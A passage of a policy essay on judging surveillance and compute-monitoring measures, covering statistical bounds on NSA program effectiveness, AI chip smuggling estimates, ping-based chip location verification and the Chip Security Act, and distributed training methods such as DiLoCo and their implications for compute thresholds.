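*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

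| Chances, with no successes | Approximate bound (3/*n*) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The Board found no concrete difference in any of the government's twelve cases. If the cases had been independent, that result would be compatible with a program that changed the outcome of up to 22% of such investigations. The three attempted attacks are even weaker evidence against the program, since one that detected 63% of plots would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time.

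The NSA made roughly 300 searches a year, according to Judge Patricia Wald, a member of the Board's majority. If none of them had a decisive result, the success rate per search is probably below 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean three successes a year. Seven such years without a success would lower that upper limit to about three successes in seven years. Even this does little to weaken the insurance argument. If the program proved decisive once every 50 years on average, the chance of no decisive result in seven years would be about 87% (0.98^7).

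However, real investigations are not independent trials. Several searches may concern the same group, so 300 searches might amount to only 50 separate chances, which would raise the bound to about 6%. Some apparent chances are also not real ones. For example, the Christmas Day bomber boarded his flight in Amsterdam, so American call records may never have been likely to expose him. The success rate also changes as people switch to other ways of communicating.

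Because the government chose the twelve cases itself, the rate among ordinary cases is probably well below 22%. However, the calculation for 300 searches assumes that the agencies would have noticed any success and told the Board about it.

A program's failures should still make people doubt it, even when they don't prove it useless. Suppose someone thinks a program is equally likely to detect half of all plots or none. A program that detects half would miss three in a row one time in eight, while a useless one would always miss them. After three misses, if all three plots were real opportunities for detection, this person should think the program is eight times as likely to be useless as to detect half of all plots. Brand and Cook were right that a record of few successes doesn't prove a program useless, but they gave too little weight to such a record as evidence.

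### A harm that has never happened

Compute monitoring might be meant to prevent a catastrophe caused by an AI model that its developer never reported. No such catastrophe has occurred, so *n* is zero and the formula allows any success rate from 0% to 100%. If the monitoring works, there will never be a catastrophe to count. The government would have to rely on intermediate results, meaning whether the steps needed for prevention succeed.

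For monitoring to prevent a catastrophe from a hidden training run, officials must detect the run, recognise that the model is dangerous, and act before it does harm. If the chance of detection is 60%, and the chances of then recognising the danger and acting in time are 50% each, monitoring would prevent 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15% of such catastrophes. Raising detection to 90% would increase this only to 22.5%, because officials would still fail at one of the later steps in three out of four detected cases.

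Some of these steps leave evidence long before any disaster. A government could count the large clusters it learned about only through monitoring. It could check how many training runs the system detected without a report from the developer, and how long before the end of training it detected them. It could also record each time the information led an official to act differently, such as by ordering a safety test.

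An intermediate result is useful only if it provides new information that somebody can act on. The NSA sent out many leads from its telephone program, but the FBI usually had the information already, so the number of leads was a poor measure of the program's value. The number of training runs reported to a government would be just as poor a measure if the companies had already announced those runs.

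Officials may find a hidden run and recognise the danger, yet have no legal power to stop it. A government that relies on such intermediate results therefore also needs to explain how it would act on a warning.

### When the insurance argument proves too much

The insurance argument can justify almost anything if a possible future disaster is all it needs. Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out that the legal reasoning behind the telephone program would also cover banking, credit card, medical and library records. The insurance argument would cover them too, because any of those records might one day expose a terrible plot, and the fact that they haven't yet would not count against collecting them.

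It can also support the opposite conclusion. A future government might use a national database of telephone calls to persecute its opponents, and a country could insure against that by never building the database. Anyone who counts remote possibilities on one side has to count them on the other, and neither Cook nor the majority did this consistently. Cook accepted Brand's long view of the program's benefits but objected that the majority's fears about privacy concerned a program that "simply does not exist". The majority gave weight to the risk of future abuse, though it had found no deliberate misuse, but gave little weight to possible future successes.

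A claimed benefit becomes impossible to test when its supporters treat every outcome as confirmation. They may argue that a year without attacks shows that surveillance deters terrorists, and that an attack shows the country needs more surveillance. Probability theory rules this out. Let *H* be the claim that the program works and *A* the event that an attack occurs. Then

P(*H*) = P(*A*) × P(*H* given *A*) + P(no *A*) × P(*H* given no *A*)

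The probability that the program works, before anyone knows the outcome, is a weighted average of the probability after a quiet year and the probability after an attack. These cannot both be higher than the average, so if a quiet year raises the probability that the program works, an attack must lower it.

A precaution is therefore justified only if its supporters say in advance what would count against it. They should describe the kind of disaster they fear, how the measure would help prevent it, and why a narrower measure would not. They should also set a date for deciding whether to continue. Brand's argument met much of this standard. She described a large plot in which analysts would need to search several companies' records quickly, accepted that low coverage would reduce the program's value, and was willing to switch to an adequate, less intrusive alternative. But she named no result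 that would have persuaded her to end the program without such an alternative, and neither the twelve cases nor the three missed attacks persuaded her to.

A government proposing a chip registry could make a more testable claim by predicting that, within two years, the registry would reveal a certain number of large clusters missing from companies' own reports. It could agree to end or redesign the registry if that did not happen. Finding none would still be ambiguous, since there might be no hidden clusters or the registry might be failing to find them. To tell the difference, the government would need to check whether the registry could find clusters that the government knew about but the registry's operators did not.

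## Chip smuggling and the case for tracking chips

Chip smuggling has happened often enough for researchers to estimate its scale, whereas nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by a hidden training run. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told senators on December 3, 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Congress may soon respond by requiring location verification, which would be the first form of compute monitoring to follow chips after they leave the country.

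### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gathers the public evidence for 2024 and 2025 from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases involve about 157,000 chips. Because newer chips are faster, Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest they think at least half of the diverted chips did. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted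 the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. The remaining cases are much smaller, down to a student who allegedly handled six chips.

Epoch AI calls the total from these cases neither a ceiling nor a floor. The total leaves out undiscovered smuggling, which is why analysts often describe it as a minimum, but courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. If the missing Megaspeed chips turned up elsewhere, the known total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true figure exceeds 300,000.

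To estimate total smuggling, researchers have to guess what share of it is detected. Suppose that half the capacity in the known cases, or about 140,000 H100-equivalents, reached China. If those cases are 25% of all smuggling, the total is 560,000. At 10% it is 1.4 million, and at 80% it is 175,000. Epoch AI's model does a more elaborate version of this calculation, drawing random values for each uncertain quantity and discounting each case separately. It gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The result depends most on the detection rate, and the model's typical rate of 25% is influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud rather than chip smuggling.

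Epoch AI made a second estimate from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplied the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the estimated number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined its two estimates into a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

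There are two other public estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, made the other. Epoch AI sets the three side by side, with 90% intervals:

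| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That number is close to both Epoch AI's count of physical chips and ChinaTalk's figure in H100-equivalents, and people who quote "450,000" do not always say which unit they mean.

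The three estimates agree partly because they share material. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method to estimate the resale market. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of $3.2 billion is hard to explain by clerical error. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, used trade data and Chinese government records and concluded in September that restricted chips were still reaching China.

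By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China and about 3% of the world's. Its figures imply that the share of China's capacity could be as low as a fifth or higher than a half. Even a fifth would be a large share to get past a policy meant to keep such chips out.

### How a signal's timing limits where a chip can be

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. No signal between a chip and a distant computer can beat that, and location verification by timing, often called ping-based verification, depends on this limit. It works in four steps:

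1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, to confirm which chip replied, and notes the time that has passed.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal covered at most 200 × *t* kilometres in both directions together, so the chip is at most

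*d* = (200 × *t*) / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres

away. A server in Singapore that gets a reply after 8 milliseconds knows that the chip is within 800 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

A slow reply is much less informative, because cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and a chip's owner can delay the reply. A chip in Malaysia on a congested connection might take 30 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it was within 3,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes Malaysia and part of China. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, since the owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light, but a long delay does not prove that the chip has moved.

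Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the allowed distance of each one. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, which corresponds to an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond. That is too coarse to tell two warehouses in the same town apart, but usually good enough to tell which country a chip is in.

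*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares the timing method with GPS, which is far more precise but easier to fake. Strictly speaking, the timing method locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Those tests don't show how well the method would work across millions of chips or against an owner trying to defeat it.

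### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough study of whether tracking chips would help. It judges each method by four criteria: whether a regulator can check the evidence (verifiability), whether the evidence is precise enough to reveal a diversion (accuracy), whether it is hard to falsify (security), and whether the regulator can collect it more than once (repeatability).

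The researchers considered five kinds of method. Three are inspections, done in person, by mail or by video. The other two are inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

They then compared the two methods that passed, pings and inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would likely detect in each scenario. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. Pings' advantage should grow as exports do, because a server can check another thousand chips at little extra cost, while inspectors have to visit more buildings.

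Because the ranking holds in all 10 million scenarios, it does not depend on the particular costs and smuggling rates fed into the model. It could still depend on an assumption that all the scenarios share. The ranking also only compares two methods, and the better one may still not be worth using.

The simulation measured detection, not deterrence. Feldgoise said that the added costs could discourage some smuggling, but that "exactly how much is unknowable". A count of detected chips can mislead about deterrence, because a method that deterred every smuggler would detect no diverted chips. The case for pings over inspections neither depends on a claim about deterrence nor provides evidence of it.

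On cost, the report calls a ping system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic and thought a purely software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is far less than the billions of dollars' worth of chips smugglers are thought to have moved, but investigating alerts would cost extra.

The number of alerts could be large. Suppose a million exported chips have to reply to a check, smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, and none of the diverted chips replies. If 2% of the other 990,000 also fail to reply because of faults, maintenance or network problems, investigators have to account for 29,800 chips, about two-thirds of which are where they should be. A large diversion would probably stand out because hundreds of chips at the same site would stop replying at once, but a diversion of a few dozen would be much harder to notice.

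The paper acknowledges that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that limit its "effectiveness and ultimate net value", and says these have received too little attention. According to the paper, location verification would generate leads for investigators and impose costs on smugglers, but the paper does not predict how much smuggling would fall.

Their recommendations reflect this caution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, should at first let companies choose their own method and, after a testing period, decide whether to require a particular one. A certified third party should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A single body should also keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. This would amount to a chip registry, and pings are of little use without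 one, because a chip's location is suspicious only if somebody knows where it should be. The registry would also make the scheme more intrusive than pings alone, because it would keep a continuing record of who has which chips.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would have required exporters to equip advanced chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser text in March 2026. Its central clause, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". A company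 could comply by using pings or, if the department allowed it, periodic audits at the buyer's site.

Supporters of tracking say BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes this argument in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, as does Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary. Dorsey also notes that engineers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100. The argument slightly overstates the government's ignorance, since BIS already uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and some checks abroad. The smuggling estimates start from prosecutions that those methods produced, though the methods seem to have uncovered the largest alleged scheme only after it had moved a great deal of hardware.

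The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In another letter, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the association, the trade group TechNet and others asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Transformer also reports Nvidia's worry that foreign customers who distrust American chips will buy other ones. Soon after the bill appeared, Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good.

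Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account of the industry's view. He said Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence.

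Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence that the basic technique is feasible, and makes it hard for the company to argue otherwise. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delays, along with other data from the servers, to judge whether chips are where they should be.

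The objection that Fleet Intelligence is "untested" is stronger. It runs on the machines of customers who agreed to install it, and nobody has published results from customers who were trying to evade it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the system covers only about 1% of the total, even if each of its 100,000 GPUs counts as two. Huang told the Senate that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

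Critics also fear that tracking could lead to something worse, such as a "kill switch" that would let the U.S. government turn off a foreign customer's chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal what the chip was computing. It adds that chip companies already collect more sensitive information about their customers' machines. The group describes pings fairly, and because they reveal so little, they are one of the milder forms of compute monitoring. But the registry behind them deserves more scrutiny than the group gives it, and so would any later proposal to use the same channel for other purposes.

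Rehman has the opposite complaint, that the bill is too weak. Periodic audits can be predictable, which gives owners time to prepare. Rehman would make them random or give very little notice. This is sensible and barely reduces privacy.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and other chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the defence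 bill, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress had not passed the package by December 5.

Congress has come close to requiring a form of location verification that has not been tested against uncooperative owners. The bill's wording softens the requirement by letting the Commerce Department begin with whatever is practicable. But if the department accepted inventory monitoring alone, companies could comply using a method that CSET found insecure.

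### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips without smuggling any, by renting time on chips in another country and sending its data over the internet. Epoch AI left such rentals out of the smuggling figures it published in April 2026 because US rules at the time generally allowed the rentals if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not plan a prohibited use. Pinging the chips would not reveal a rental, because they would be where the exporter said they would be.

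IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between where a chip is, who is using it, and what they are using it for. Location verification answers only the first question. The other two require identity checks and some knowledge of customers' workloads, which are more intrusive and harder to carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it "structurally very difficult" to verify what a buyer inside China intends to do with a chip, even when the sale is legal.

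US rules have gradually moved towards the second question. In January 2026, a BIS rule required some exporters applying for a licence to list any remote users who were located in, or had parent companies in, China or seven other countries or territories. These exporters also had to show that the buyer would screen its customers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises guidance from May, which confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. A Chinese company therefore could not buy these chips for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the seller had a licence, but it could still rent the use of chips in a data centre owned by someone else.

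The Commerce Department then turned to rented computing power. On November 16, Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported a new rule, which took effect on November 19. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says the rule is aimed at Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia plans to apply it worldwide.

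To obey the rule, a data-centre operator must know who its large customers are and who ultimately owns them. As with other identity checks, a customer could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting its work among providers. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so nobody can yet say whether Chinese companies have lost access or found it elsewhere.

Smuggling and renting are substitutes, which makes either measure harder to judge. Location verification could make smuggling more expensive and so push Chinese companies towards foreign data centres. A fall in smuggling would then overstate the effect on China's total computing power. The November rule could have the reverse effect by making smuggled chips more valuable. There is some precedent for this in April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The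 *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between then and July. An evaluation of tracking alone could miss these shifts, so the two measures need to be evaluated together.

### Leads, higher costs or fewer smuggled chips

The best argument for tracking chips is that an early lead could stop later shipments that would otherwise go through. Such leads could be more useful than those from the NSA's telephone records, because smuggling seems to be concentrated in a few large operations that buy repeatedly. Prosecutors say the alleged Supermicro scheme grew over time. If the first few hundred chips had stopped replying to location checks, or had replied too slowly to be where the buyer claimed, BIS might have blocked the later, much larger shipments.

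The Megaspeed case shows how much chip tracking depends on the investigation that follows. Even without pings, Nvidia's inventory and Megaspeed's import records reveal a gap of about 50,000 GPUs, and the authorities have still not publicly established where the chips went. Pings might have revealed the gap sooner, but explaining it would still have required investigators and the cooperation of foreign governments.

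As for costs, a rough calculation shows how far they would have to rise. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. Let *r* be that multiple and *q* the share of shipments that a smuggler loses to enforcement. Ignoring other expenses, the smuggler breaks even when (1 − *q*) × *r* = 1, or

*q* = 1 − 1/*r*

If smugglers can sell chips for 1.5 times what they paid, smuggling stops being profitable once enforcement catches a third of shipments. If they can sell for twice what they paid, enforcement must catch half. Other expenses and the fear of prison would lower these thresholds, while scarcer chips would raise them by pushing up resale prices. By the time a chip fails to respond to a ping, the smuggler may already have been paid, and the chip keeps working in China. Because tracking doesn't itself intercept chips, it deters smuggling only if it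 regularly leads to prosecutions or refused sales.

It would also be hard to tell whether smuggling had fallen. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of chips smuggled in 2025 alone runs from 110,000 to 751,000, with a median of 280,000. If tracking cut the true number by half, to 140,000, it would still be inside that interval. The number of smuggled chips detected might even rise. If 25% of 280,000 smuggled chips were detected, that would be 70,000 chips. If tracking halved the smuggling and raised the detection rate to 60%, 84,000 would be detected, and critics could cite the increase as proof of failure. To measure the effect, the Commerce Department would need a better baseline before the requirement begins.

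The evidence therefore supports the first two benefits that CSET identified, though mostly through reasoning and simulation. The effect of tracking on the number of smuggled chips is unknown. This evidence is probably enough for suitability, and tracking would need less proof under the Board's approach than the NSA's program did, because the location of a company's hardware is much less private than a person's telephone calls. Necessity is less certain. CNAS recommended tracking but also suggested that exporters notify BIS of every sale and change of ownership, which would also help investigators. *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, a BetaNews article based on Reuters reporting, says that American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments. These devices affect only shipments that officials already suspect, but for that reason they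 cannot find a scheme that nobody suspects. No published study compares what these alternatives would detect with what pings would add.

Halving the number of smuggled chips would be a considerable achievement if the United States wants to limit China's total computing power, but it would not be nearly enough to prevent every undeclared training run above 10^26 operations. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could complete such a run in 100 days. Those chips represent less than 5% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. However, the developer would have to gather the chips in one cluster or find a way to train across several.

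## Training spread across many small sites

A training run is easiest to find when all its chips are in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. A government can find a site that size from satellite images or electricity records even if its owner reports nothing. Many proposals for compute monitoring depend on this visibility because it lets governments check what developers say about themselves. Distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on chips at several sites linked by ordinary or long-distance networks, could weaken that check by making each site smaller.

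### Why developers normally use one large site

To train a model on many chips, developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. At every step, each group calculates how its copy should change, and the groups average their changes before continuing. For a large model, this means sending an enormous amount of data between the groups at every step.

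Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example based on DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, or weights. Each one takes up 32 bits, and each site has to both send and receive the full set. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 million bits a second, one exchange would take

(2 × 671 billion × 32) / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds,

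or about eight days. Training the model took roughly 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last more than 5,000 years. Connections inside a data centre are thousands of times faster, which is why developers put their chips in the same building.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that lets sites communicate much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication", describe a cycle with four steps:

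1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the new version.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ₁ to θₖ are the copies at the end of it, the average difference is

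Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / *k*

The new shared model is θ minus a multiple of Δ, adjusted for the direction of the updates in earlier rounds. With 500 steps in a round, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in standard training.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on small models, with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight sites trained a model of 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Standard training with the same compute in the same time reached 15.30. A standard run with the same compute but eight times the training time reached 14.72. DiLoCo therefore saved communication and time in this test but did not make the best possible use of the compute.

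Merging also works less well as the number of sites grows, because the copies drift apart. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in one data centre to produce an equally good model.

### What developers have trained this way

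The largest published training run over ordinary internet connections is Covenant-72B, completed by March 2026. Its developers, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026), let anyone join or leave without permission. They expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware. Each participant sent only the largest changes to its copy of the model and rounded them heavily, which made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. A validator scored the contributions and chose which ones to merge.

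The team trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard rule estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. For this model, that gives

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

the same figure that Rahman (2026) gives in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in ordinary data centres and released in 2023. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the two teams used different data and training recipes. Meta trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but the Covenant team had newer data, which may explain part of its result. At best,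 the project matched a model that was almost three years old. An earlier model trained over the internet, Consilience 40B, scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

Google has been working on a version for its own data centres. In Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, sites no longer wait for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that breaks down catches up later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared it with standard training in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, using models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found almost no difference in quality. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% with standard training.

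Their results for very large systems come from simulating 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. They estimated that the new method would do useful work for 88% of the available time, compared with 27% for standard training, or 58% if standard training could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Their actual experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. Douillard (2026) adds in the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, that Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links that existing data centres could plausibly provide.

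Kryś and colleagues distinguish projects in which one organisation coordinates several sites from community projects such as Covenant-72B, in which many people contribute chips. Large companies' multi-site projects remain easy to see because each site is still large. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of single-site speed, but each data centre held about 1,500 GPUs. Community projects are visible too, because they recruit in public. Governments worry more about a single developer secretly using many small sites, but nobody has publicly documented such a run.

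### How far these runs are from the frontier and from legal thresholds

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (over the internet, 2024) | 6 × 10^22 | One-eighth |
| Covenant-72B (over the internet, 2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | – |
| Marin 535B (conventional, begun in September 2026) | About 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 21 times |
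| GPT-4 (conventional, 2023, estimated) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 times |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 208 times |

Covenant-72B is above 10^23 FLOP, where the EU's lighter duties begin, but it is small even compared with other open projects. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens. By the same six-operations rule, this run will use about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Its computing time was a charitable gift.

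At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The compute used in such training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in five to five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade, because community projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

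Epoch AI estimates, based partly on earlier networks of shared computers, that training over the internet could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times the compute of the runs it studied. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's, though Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are too different for a direct comparison. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which could have paid for enough AI chips for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

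The compute used in distributed training has recently grown more slowly than its long-term trend. INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, finished training in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute about 16 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier, so these runs do not show the gap closing, though two runs are too few to establish a new trend.

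Legal thresholds stay fixed while the leading companies' training runs keep growing, so a model trained over the internet could cross a threshold long before it matched those companies' models. If training compute grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, such runs would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in spring 2027 and the 10^26 threshold around the end of that year. At fivefold a year, they would cross the first in early 2028 and the second in mid-2029. A public project has no need to hide that it has crossed a threshold, but if hundreds of strangers supplied the chips, regulators may have trouble deciding who must report it.

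### What a simulation suggests about hidden runs

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international ban on large training runs. Rahman built a simulator to study whether developers could evade such rules, and concludes that a developer using only hardware below proposed reporting sizes could cross the lower compute thresholds cheaply, but would have to spend billions of dollars to cross 10^26 FLOP.

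This conclusion goes far beyond any experiment. The simulated run at 10^26 FLOP uses about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Rahman estimated the efficiency loss from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. The claim about the lower thresholds deserves more confidence because it is closer to what people have done.

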